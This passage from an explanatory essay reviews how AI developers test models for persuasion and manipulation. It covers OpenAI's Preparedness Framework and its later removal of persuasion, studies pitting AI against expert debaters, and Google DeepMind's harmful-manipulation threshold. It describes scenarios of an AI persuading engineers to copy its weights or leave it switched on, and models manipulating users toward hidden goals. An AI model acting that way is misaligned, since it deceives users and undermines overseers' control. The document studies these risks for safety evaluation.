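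Shevlane later co-founded Mantic, a forecasting startup. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for how regulation in its sector will develop.

The best AI systems already get high forecasting scores, but this doesn't seem enough to show that they have the political strategy capability, or something close to it. One reason is that many of the questions have little to do with politics. The Metaculus Cup asked whether American states or EU countries would restrict the building of data centres, but it also asked about a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. ForecastBench includes questions generated automatically from databases such as Yahoo! Finance, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A developer could avoid this problem by using only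 political questions, as Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

But even a high score on political questions may reflect extensive research more than political insight. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than ours and that its main advantage is speed. AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. This would help someone predict which party will win, but it wouldn't show a party how to win over its rivals.

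A strategist also has to know what would happen if somebody acted differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on both kinds of question, and the systems did significantly worse on the conditional ones. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasting than the top human forecasters.

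Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose the Farmers' system has records of 100 earlier negotiations. Some leaders were in a strong position and others in a weak one, and each had to choose which of two possible partners to approach first.

| | Larger partner first | Smaller partner first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong leaders | 32 of 40 succeeded (80%) | 9 of 10 succeeded (90%) |
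| Weak leaders | 2 of 10 succeeded (20%) | 12 of 40 succeeded (30%) |
| All leaders | 34 of 50 succeeded (68%) | 21 of 50 succeeded (42%) |

If the system used only the last row, it would predict a 68% chance of success for leaders who started with the larger partner and 42% for those who started with the smaller one. Both forecasts would be accurate on average. But both strong and weak leaders did better when they started with the smaller partner. The totals are misleading because most strong leaders, who usually succeeded anyway, started with the larger one. So a system could forecast respectably from these totals and still advise the Farmers to start with the wrong party.

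According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a choice, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. A simulated parliament might work the same way, and would test political strategy much better than a forecasting tournament. It could also include rivals who respond. The Liberals, for example, may raise their demands once they realise how badly the Farmers need them, whereas a forecast is unlikely to change the course of a hantavirus outbreak.

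Forecasting scores may still help rule out skill at political strategy, since a model that is very bad at predicting how politicians will behave is probably not a strong strategist.

### Did anyone test political strategy?

Within months, Google tested its own models for some of the capabilities on the 2023 list. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on its first Gemini models, cites Shevlane and colleagues and describes tests of cyber-offence, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines persuasion and deception in a single entry and has no entry for political strategy.

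The researchers tested whether Gemini models could persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversations, with mixed results. Such conversations can't show how a model would handle several parties with conflicting interests. The self-proliferation tests covered tasks such as acquiring resources, but the report doesn't mention any attempt to win over an engineer.

Later safety evaluations also covered different subjects. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security, but not persuasion or political strategy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports findings on strategic deception separately from those on persuasion and manipulation, consistent with the 2023 table, but its conclusions don't mention political strategy.

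*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should compare AI persuasion directly with real campaign advertising. That comparison still separates persuasion from political strategy, because it tests political messages. A model that writes better adverts than a campaign team may be unable to judge which voters to court or which rival to make a deal with.

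Researchers outside this line of safety testing came closer to measuring political strategy. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (2024) cites Welfare Diplomacy (a 2023 benchmark for cooperation between language models), a simulation of world wars with multiple AI agents, and work on language models as corporate lobbyists. At least the first two involve several actors, as the definition of political strategy requires.

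Cost may be one reason safety evaluations have neglected political strategy. A basic persuasion experiment needs only a conversation and a survey before and after it. A realistic test of political strategy needs several players and a long negotiation, and the result may depend a lot on luck. In the coalition example, approaching the parties in the right order succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 36% for the wrong order. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 120 negotiations with each order. They could save money by having AIs play the other parties, but a system that can outmanoeuvre other AIs won't necessarily do as well against experienced politicians.

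## OpenAI: persuasion adopted as a tracked risk and then removed

In December 2023 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of four risks that could stop the company from releasing a model. The framework set out how OpenAI would test whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it would do if they could. The other three risks were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About sixteen months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the list.

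Earlier in 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had listed deception separately from persuasion. OpenAI recombined the two by including tests of deception and social engineering in its persuasion category. OpenAI had no category for political strategy.

### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI wrote that the category covered "risks related to convincing people to change their beliefs", or to act on what a model produces. It graded a model by the kind of human persuasion the model could replace. A polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a voter normally takes a lot of work. A model could produce any persuasive content within its ability at almost no cost, so it could be dangerous without being more persuasive than a person.

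| Level | What the model's content is as persuasive as | What OpenAI thought this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
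| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI planned to score each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse some requests, or giving access only to trusted users. If a model scored high without safeguards, OpenAI would also tighten its security in case someone tried to steal the model. For persuasion, OpenAI thought the likely thieves included foreign disinformation groups.

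The high level is hard to apply because OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent is. Presumably it meant somebody like a national politician or the leader of a mass movement. But these people owe much of their influence to reputation, organisation and years of work, so it is unclear how persuasive a single article or conversation would have to be to match them. The gap between an ordinary op-ed and a national leader is also very large, and the table does not specify where in it a brilliant barrister or salesman would fall. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

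The critical level sounds like Bostrom's superpower, but Bostrom asked whether an AI was far more skilled than the particular people it was dealing with, while OpenAI asked whether it could persuade almost anyone. OpenAI's test is much harder to meet if the AI needs only one accomplice. An AI with a 5% chance of persuading any given engineer to copy it to an outside computer would fall far short of the critical level. But if it could approach 60 engineers, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. In practice, an engineer who refused would probably report the attempt, so the AI might not get to try many times.

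OpenAI's standard also doesn't specify who does the persuading. The word "weapon" suggests a human user, but OpenAI was also worried about misalignment. It said that before it could safely work on a model with critical abilities, it would need dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but he thought its critical thresholds were too high and warned that all could be lost if OpenAI set them wrong. He objected to the critical thresholds in general, but his objection seems especially strong for persuasion, since an AI that OpenAI would not have classed as critical would seriously endanger the engineers in the example above.

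The Decoder quoted a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Bostrom had doubted that an AI could have one superpower for long without the others. If Altman was right, a test of general intelligence would give no warning of a dangerously persuasive AI, and OpenAI would need a separate test for persuasion.

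### What the tests measured

The 2023 framework included imagined test results, with blanks instead of numbers, to illustrate how OpenAI might justify a rating. Some of these tests resembled Bostrom's story about the gatekeeper. In one, a model tried to get OpenAI's employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location. In another, employees had to notice that ChatGPT was giving them code with a hidden flaw. The framework also imagined a test of long-term conversations with a "digital friend", much like the companion that worried Barnes.

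OpenAI later published results from simpler tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The models it tested are now old, so their scores are useful mainly as a record of how OpenAI applied its levels.

| Model | Task | Who judged, or whom the model had to persuade | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | Change opinions on political topics | Human participants | Beat professional human-written articles in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall | Borderline medium |
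| GPT-4o, voice | Change which party people would support | Over 3,800 people in American states | 65% of the human effect in conversation, 78% with audio clips | Low |
| o3-mini | Answer opinions posted on Reddit | Human raters | 80th to 90th percentile of human replies | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Obtain money, or get somebody to say a codeword | GPT-4o | Got a payment in 57% of games, and the codeword in 72% | Medium |

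OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by measuring changes in people's opinions, using thresholds it had fixed in advance. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the text version only just reached the medium level. The model scored low in every other category, but OpenAI used the highest score as the overall rating, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

For the voice test, OpenAI chose states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, the effects had almost vanished, to an estimated 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI audio clips. A single conversation with an AI may therefore influence people much less than the first survey suggests.

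The o3-mini test used r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI showed human raters a reply written by either a forum member or a model, and collected 3,000 ratings of persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply is rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 also scored in the 80th to 90th percentile.

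These ratings have two weaknesses as evidence about the framework's levels. First, raters judged how persuasive a reply was, but nobody measured whether it changed their minds, and people can admire an argument without acting on it. Second, a percentile can't show how close a model is to the high level. OpenAI regarded a result far above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman, but a model could write better replies than nearly everyone on Reddit and still have far less influence than a national leader.

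In a further test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages written by different OpenAI models. They chose o1's message over GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time. The test did not measure how persuasive the models are compared with humans.

OpenAI also had its models play two games against GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received 100 dollars and should use it rationally. Without safeguards, o3-mini got a payment in 79% of 1,000 games but only 9% of the available money, or about 11 dollars per successful game. In MakeMeSay, OpenAI's version of the Google DeepMind game, GPT-4o replaces the unsuspecting person, and the model wins only if GPT-4o can't guess the codeword afterwards.

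Games like these are cheap to run, and they come closer to testing trickery than a political essay does. But GPT-4o has no financial needs and no experience of being cheated, so a person might fall for different tricks than it does.

OpenAI reported only the two games when it gave GPT-4.5 a medium score, so the rating was not based on any direct comparison with humans. A single persuasion level also hides the fact that different models did best depending on the game and the measure. GPT-4.5 got paid most often, partly by asking for just two or three dollars, while a model called deep research extracted the most money, 21% of the total. But deep research won MakeMeSay only 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o.

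In the same system card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach. Real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, how widely they distribute it and how it reaches its audience over time. OpenAI had found that influence operations on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The digital friend from the 2023 framework would have tested this better than either game.

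Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared how several AI companies tested for dangerous capabilities, also thought OpenAI had begun by measuring the wrong thing. He considered it relatively implausible that the danger would come from a model changing Americans' political opinions, and proposed that companies instead test whether models can build rapport, manipulate people and deceive them. He therefore preferred OpenAI's games to its earlier work on political opinions, and approved of Google DeepMind's dialogues, in which models tried to win a user's trust or get the user to follow a suspicious link.

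His proposal makes sense if the worry is an AI that seeks power for itself, since it would gain far more from an engineer's trust than from changing a voter's opinion about pensions. It makes less sense for the dangers Kokotajlo and Barnes described, in which the change in political opinion is the harm. A company worried about both dangers would need both kinds of test.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

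In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. It described the change in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

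1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which the capability could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker.
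5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed to meet. The severity criterion can't explain much of the change, because OpenAI had nearly the same standard in 2023, when it put persuasion on the list. It defined a catastrophic risk then as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or the death or severe harm of many people.

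The fourth criterion doesn't clearly exclude persuasion either. Propaganda is very old, but an outcome can count as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost, and OpenAI's 2023 framework defined persuasive capability entirely in terms of cost. Measurability is a more likely problem, given OpenAI's doubts about its own tests in the GPT-4.5 system card. The fifth criterion may be the hardest to meet. A propaganda campaign usually works slowly, and its opponents can reply to it. But slow harm can also be hard to reverse. In Barnes's scenarios, society gradually becomes worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, so the damage may never become obvious.

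The risk also depends on how persuasive the model is. A model that writes decent op-eds is unlikely to kill thousands of people, but one at the old critical level could perhaps persuade an officer to launch a missile, which would be both severe and immediate. OpenAI could reasonably reply that no model was close to that level. However, the new framework has "research categories" for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into these categories but did not move persuasion.

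OpenAI also justified the removal by saying that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shevlane and colleagues had made a similar argument for excluding structural risks from model evaluation. If voters hear from thousands of chatbots made by dozens of companies, one company may not help much by holding back one model. The argument is weaker for a fraudster who uses a single model to empty people's bank accounts, and weaker still for a model that manipulates the people guarding it.

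OpenAI said other measures would cover persuasion instead. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage rules ban political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI also said it would continue to investigate misuse such as influence operations, study how models affect users' emotional well-being, and support technical standards and state laws that help people find out where AI-generated content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring models after release.

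At least some of these rules already existed while OpenAI was tracking persuasion. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces a warning that OpenAI sent when somebody used its service to generate political speeches. OpenAI demanded that the user immediately stop any use that broke its rules on campaigning and lobbying, and threatened further action if the problem continued after three days. So OpenAI seems to enforce the ban, but the case also suggests that campaigners are hard to tell from people studying speeches, because their requests may look the same.

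Under the capability thresholds in its 2023 framework, OpenAI had to assess how persuasive a model was before releasing it, and withhold it if it was too dangerous. A usage rule takes effect only after release, and works only if OpenAI catches the person who breaks it. Closing a customer's account would not stop a disinformation group that had stolen the model, or a misaligned model acting on its own.

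The 2025 framework still partly covers models that might trick people while acting on their own. One research category, long-range autonomy, concerns models that can carry out long attacks without human direction, including successful social engineering where necessary. Another, on undermining safeguards, includes deception. But OpenAI left most of what people might do with a persuasive model to its usage rules. The company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its approach to persuasion may change again.

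Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, gave persuasion less prominence. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. Propaganda does its damage through the choices of people who believe it, so it fits this definition poorly. Anthropic (2024) required stricter safeguards for higher-risk capabilities, but its examples were autonomous research and help with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not persuasion. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), so these examples mainly show its position while OpenAI was still tracking persuasion.

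### AI against expert persuaders

OpenAI's tests had compared its models with articles, Reddit users and other models. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported a much tougher comparison. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, AI models from several companies competed against people who were unusually good at persuasion or did it for a living. The researchers instructed the AIs to rely on information, the strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in 2025.

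The first experiment measured opinion change on the same 0 to 100 scale as the 2025 study, but some people talked to a human persuader instead of an AI. The conversations covered ten policies and typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The second experiment repeated this with coached debaters. The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with the control group.

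| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 people in a three-week tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, coached | About 8 more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

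The researchers tried to get the best from the human debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had picked the policies they thought they could argue for best, and the top persuader could win £1,000. The coaching tool showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. After using it, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could easily have been chance. Even the highest estimated effect for an individual human was four points below the AI's.

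This puts AI well above the old medium level, which OpenAI had defined partly by a conversation with a random person. The AIs moved opinions almost three times as far as random people did. We can't tell from the study whether they had reached the high level, because the benchmark for that level was a country-wide change agent, and even a world champion debater is not one. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a medium-risk model but needed effective safeguards to release a high-risk one. The old scale would therefore be least helpful for telling medium from high, which is the distinction OpenAI would now need to make.

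The critical level still looks a long way off. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. That is an impressive result, but about half of the opponents remained unconvinced, and telling a researcher you support a policy is much easier than acting against your own interests.

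The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI was more persuasive because it could answer more objections with more facts, without needing a trick that no human could think of. This gives some support to one of the precautions Bostrom considered, letting a confined AI communicate only through a slow text channel. But the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so a person guarding the AI would hardly be safe.

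All of these conversations were in writing, which favors AI because human debaters and canvassers can't use their voices or facial expressions. As in the 2025 study, the conversations were also too short to measure the influence of a long-term companion.

The final experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and AIs each tried to get people to donate real money to Save the Children, and the AIs were more than three times as effective. The 18 canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, had 1,020 of these conversations. OpenAI's 2023 illustration of a medium-level model included a donations test in which the model did no better than human-written appeals, so this result is another sign that AI has passed that level.

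Raising money for charity is also closer to the kind of test Stein-Perlman wanted, because it requires people to act. It is still far from the test in which a model tries to get an OpenAI employee to copy its weights. The donors gave some money to a respectable charity, while the employee would have to betray their employer, and risk losing their career or being prosecuted, to help a model they were supposed to keep under control.

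## Google DeepMind and the EU: from persuasion to harmful manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a related danger, "harmful manipulation", to its safety rules. The European Union had already used that term in July, in a code of practice for AI companies. Harmful manipulation seems narrower than persuasion, since it leaves out harmless influence and, on most accounts, honest argument. A company that wants to measure it has to decide which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate, which Bostrom never had to do when he wrote about changing a guard's mind.

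### Reasons and tricks

Google DeepMind's later experiments rely on a distinction that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues drew in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). The paper's 20 authors, most of whom worked at Google, include Toby Shevlane, whose 2023 list of dangerous capabilities had put honest persuasion and trickery in one entry.

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. This excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of somebody's circumstances. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability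 to decide for themselves. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs, but making somebody feel guilty can also be manipulative, even if every word is true.

Rational persuasion and manipulation can produce the same change of mind. An AI might convince a voter to support a new school tax by showing her the school's accounts, or by suggesting that her neighbours will despise her if she doesn't. An opinion survey would record the same result in both cases.

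El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation always involves some process harm, because it undermines a person's autonomy even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, an AI might use good arguments to convince somebody to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

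Google DeepMind's researchers concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes are hard to predict. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad, and most companies already had rules against harmful outcomes such as self-harm. Preventing manipulation should also prevent some bad outcomes, because people whose judgement an AI has impaired are more likely to make bad decisions.

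The paper ranks six mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of process harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), rank highest. Seeming human, building trust and rapport, and changing how choices appear rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks last. Telling a hurried commuter that the train is faster than the car is personalised, but it appeals to a reason he actually has. Personalisation is dangerous when it makes other methods work better, which it can do by directing frightening messages at anxious people, for instance.

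Rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. A test that labelled the whole conversation as either one would be wrong, so researchers have to assess each of the coach's sentences separately.

### Early tests of charm and lying

A month before that paper appeared, another Google DeepMind team published tests that did not yet use this distinction. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested Gemini 1.0 models for "persuasion and deception" in conversations with paid participants. There were four main tasks:

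- In Charm Offensive, the model chatted with a stranger and tried to build a personal connection.
- In Hidden Agenda, it posed as a helpful assistant while trying to get the person to click a suspicious link, look something up or run some code.
- In Money Talks, it tried to persuade the person to give money to charity.
- In Web of Lies, it argued for either the true or the false answer to a factual question.

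The models were fairly good at seeming likeable, and some people did what the hidden agenda required. But the models were better at leading people to true answers than to false ones. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. Google has released several generations of Gemini since then, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

The tasks still help show what a narrower category would keep. Hidden Agenda and the dishonest half of Web of Lies test manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. Money Talks might not, because a model could win donations by accurately explaining what the charity does. Web of Lies was the best suited to the new distinction, because it compared honest and dishonest persuasion on the same kind of question.

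### A threshold for misuse

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around critical capability levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the rules, the company published the first version in May 2024 and the second in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version that September, which added a level for harmful manipulation. Each part of that level's definition narrows the category.

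| Part of the definition | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful manipulative capabilities" | Skill at manipulation | Skill at rational persuasion alone |
| "Could be misused" | Somebody could use the skill to do harm, even if nobody has yet | A model that manipulates for its own ends |
| "Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" | Large effects that can be repeated | A lucky success, or a slight change of opinion |
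| "In identified high stakes contexts" | A setting that the company has picked out as serious | Everyday choices, such as which film to watch |
| Over the course of interactions with the model | The target deals with the model itself | Leaflets that a model writes and people hand out |
| Additional expected harm at severe scale | Severe harm beyond what would have happened anyway | Minor harm, or harm that manipulators could already do |

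The wording does not specify how large a change counts as substantial. It also lets the company decide which contexts to identify, so a company that identified only elections and banking could miss a model that was very good at manipulating judges.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A separate part of the framework covers misalignment together with the use of AI for machine learning research. The capabilities it names include stealth and situational awareness, but not manipulation. The harmful manipulation threshold would therefore be a poor fit for the behavior Bostrom feared, such as an AI charming an engineer into leaving it switched on, because nobody would be misusing the AI.

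In a post about its experiments, Google DeepMind (2026) called the level "exploratory". When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative mentioned a new set of evaluations that included studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google used this approach in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

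### Ten thousand participants in three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues published the full study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in March 2026. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subject areas and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

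Participants first recorded an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, or divided a sum of money between two investments. After learning more about the subject, they answered again. The researchers then gave them two chances to act on their answer.

| Area | What participants considered | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national issue, such as live facial recognition by American police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
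| Finance | How to divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the same way |
| Health | Which of two supplements to choose for sleep, digestion or inflammation | Ask to speak to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. They divided participants at random into three groups. One group talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. The second talked to a version that had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. The third, a control group, turned over cards with arguments printed on them instead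 of talking to an AI.

The cards were one-sided too. Someone in the control group might read three arguments for the stable fund and three against the risky one. This is a more demanding comparison than one with people who receive no information, but the cards still differ from the AI in more than one way, including that they can't answer questions or respond to doubts.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. People "flipped" if they started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards and crossed the midpoint. People who started neutral or already agreed "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

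The table below converts the study's counts into percentages. Each cell lists the results for the cards, the AI with only a hidden goal, and the AI instructed to manipulate, in that order.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Strengthened | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Acted in principle | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
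| Committed money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

The researchers report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking to the AI with instructions to manipulate and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 327/175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore

1.87 / 0.54 ≈ 3.4.

The proportion of people who flipped rose from 35% to 65%, so they were a little under twice as likely to flip, not 3.4 times as likely.

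The AI was most influential in finance, where both versions had more effect than the cards on beliefs and on investing the bonus. In public policy, both versions changed more beliefs and gained more petition signatures, but the increase in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the AI without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

The weak results in health may be due as much to the experiment as to people's resistance to bad medical advice. Health participants found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other areas did, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it less engaging. The health cards also worked unusually well. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, which people may find more convincing than financial analysts' views.

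Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States, 22 showed significant differences. Most differences between the United Kingdom and the United States were not significant. In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act in principle and commit money. A company that measured only how its model changed British and American beliefs could badly misjudge what the model would get people in India to do.

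### Did more manipulation bring more influence?

The researchers measured how often the AI tried to manipulate people by looking for eight techniques in its replies: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or vilifying another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another AI system counted these techniques, but only in the conversations about public policy.

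Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. So an AI may manipulate people even when it is only given a goal. For example, an advertiser who asked a chatbot to sell a product might get some manipulation even if they meant it to be honest.

In public policy, the version told to manipulate did so more than three times as often, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Across all three areas, the version told to manipulate did significantly better on three of the 12 outcomes: strengthening beliefs in finance, and both flipping and strengthening beliefs in health. We don't know how much more it manipulated people in finance and health, because the researchers did not count techniques there.

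Akbulut and colleagues also checked which techniques were correlated with success. Participants tended to change their beliefs less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it vilified another group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because the AI might turn to guilt only after somebody has rejected its other arguments. Stubborn people would then hear more appeals to guilt and also change their minds less. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few may be due to chance.

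The counts are uncertain. The AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear, expert-labelled examples, but it agreed with lay raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples. Experts agreed slightly more often with the judge than with the lay raters. If the judge often misclassified fair warnings as appeals to fear, a real connection between manipulation and influence would be harder to detect.

A company testing a model for manipulation probably needs to both count its manipulative techniques and measure their effects. A company that checked only for techniques such as guilt trips and false promises might approve a very influential model. If it checked only whether users changed their minds, it might approve a model that constantly bullied them without persuading them, which El-Sayed and colleagues would say still wronged them.

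The study shows less about what manipulation achieves beyond honest persuasion. The researchers call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because good arguments may have caused some of the change. They also say that rational persuasion requires transparent goals, but both versions of the AI hid theirs. A third version that stated its goal and argued honestly would have given a clearer comparison.

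The experiments did not measure harm directly either. Moving imaginary savings from a risky fund to a stable one might be wise, and reasonable people can sign either petition. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm because, they explain, causing participants real harm would be unethical. That is sensible for an experiment, but whether a model meets the threshold's hardest condition, additional harm at a severe scale, remains a matter of judgement. They also did not test how well people could use the model to write propaganda, or how groups and whole societies might respond.

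### Gaining power by telling the truth

A definition that excludes rational persuasion may miss much of what makes AI persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. A model that followed this instruction might use none of the eight techniques and still change more minds than one that relied on guilt.

Suppose 49,000 people in a town support the Reds and 51,000 support the Blues. The Reds have an AI that honestly persuades 3% of Blue supporters (1,530 people) to switch, and the Reds win by 50,530 to 49,470. If the AI's owner had offered it to the Blues instead, the Reds would have lost, so the owner may have had more say over the result than any voter, even though the AI tricked nobody.

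El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can have harmful outcomes, but propose addressing them with separate rules, such as companies' existing policies on dangerous content. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly set the question aside. A defender of the narrower category could also argue that the 1,530 voters had good reasons for changing their minds, as voters are supposed to in elections. A rule against all effective persuasion would restrict teachers, doctors and politicians.

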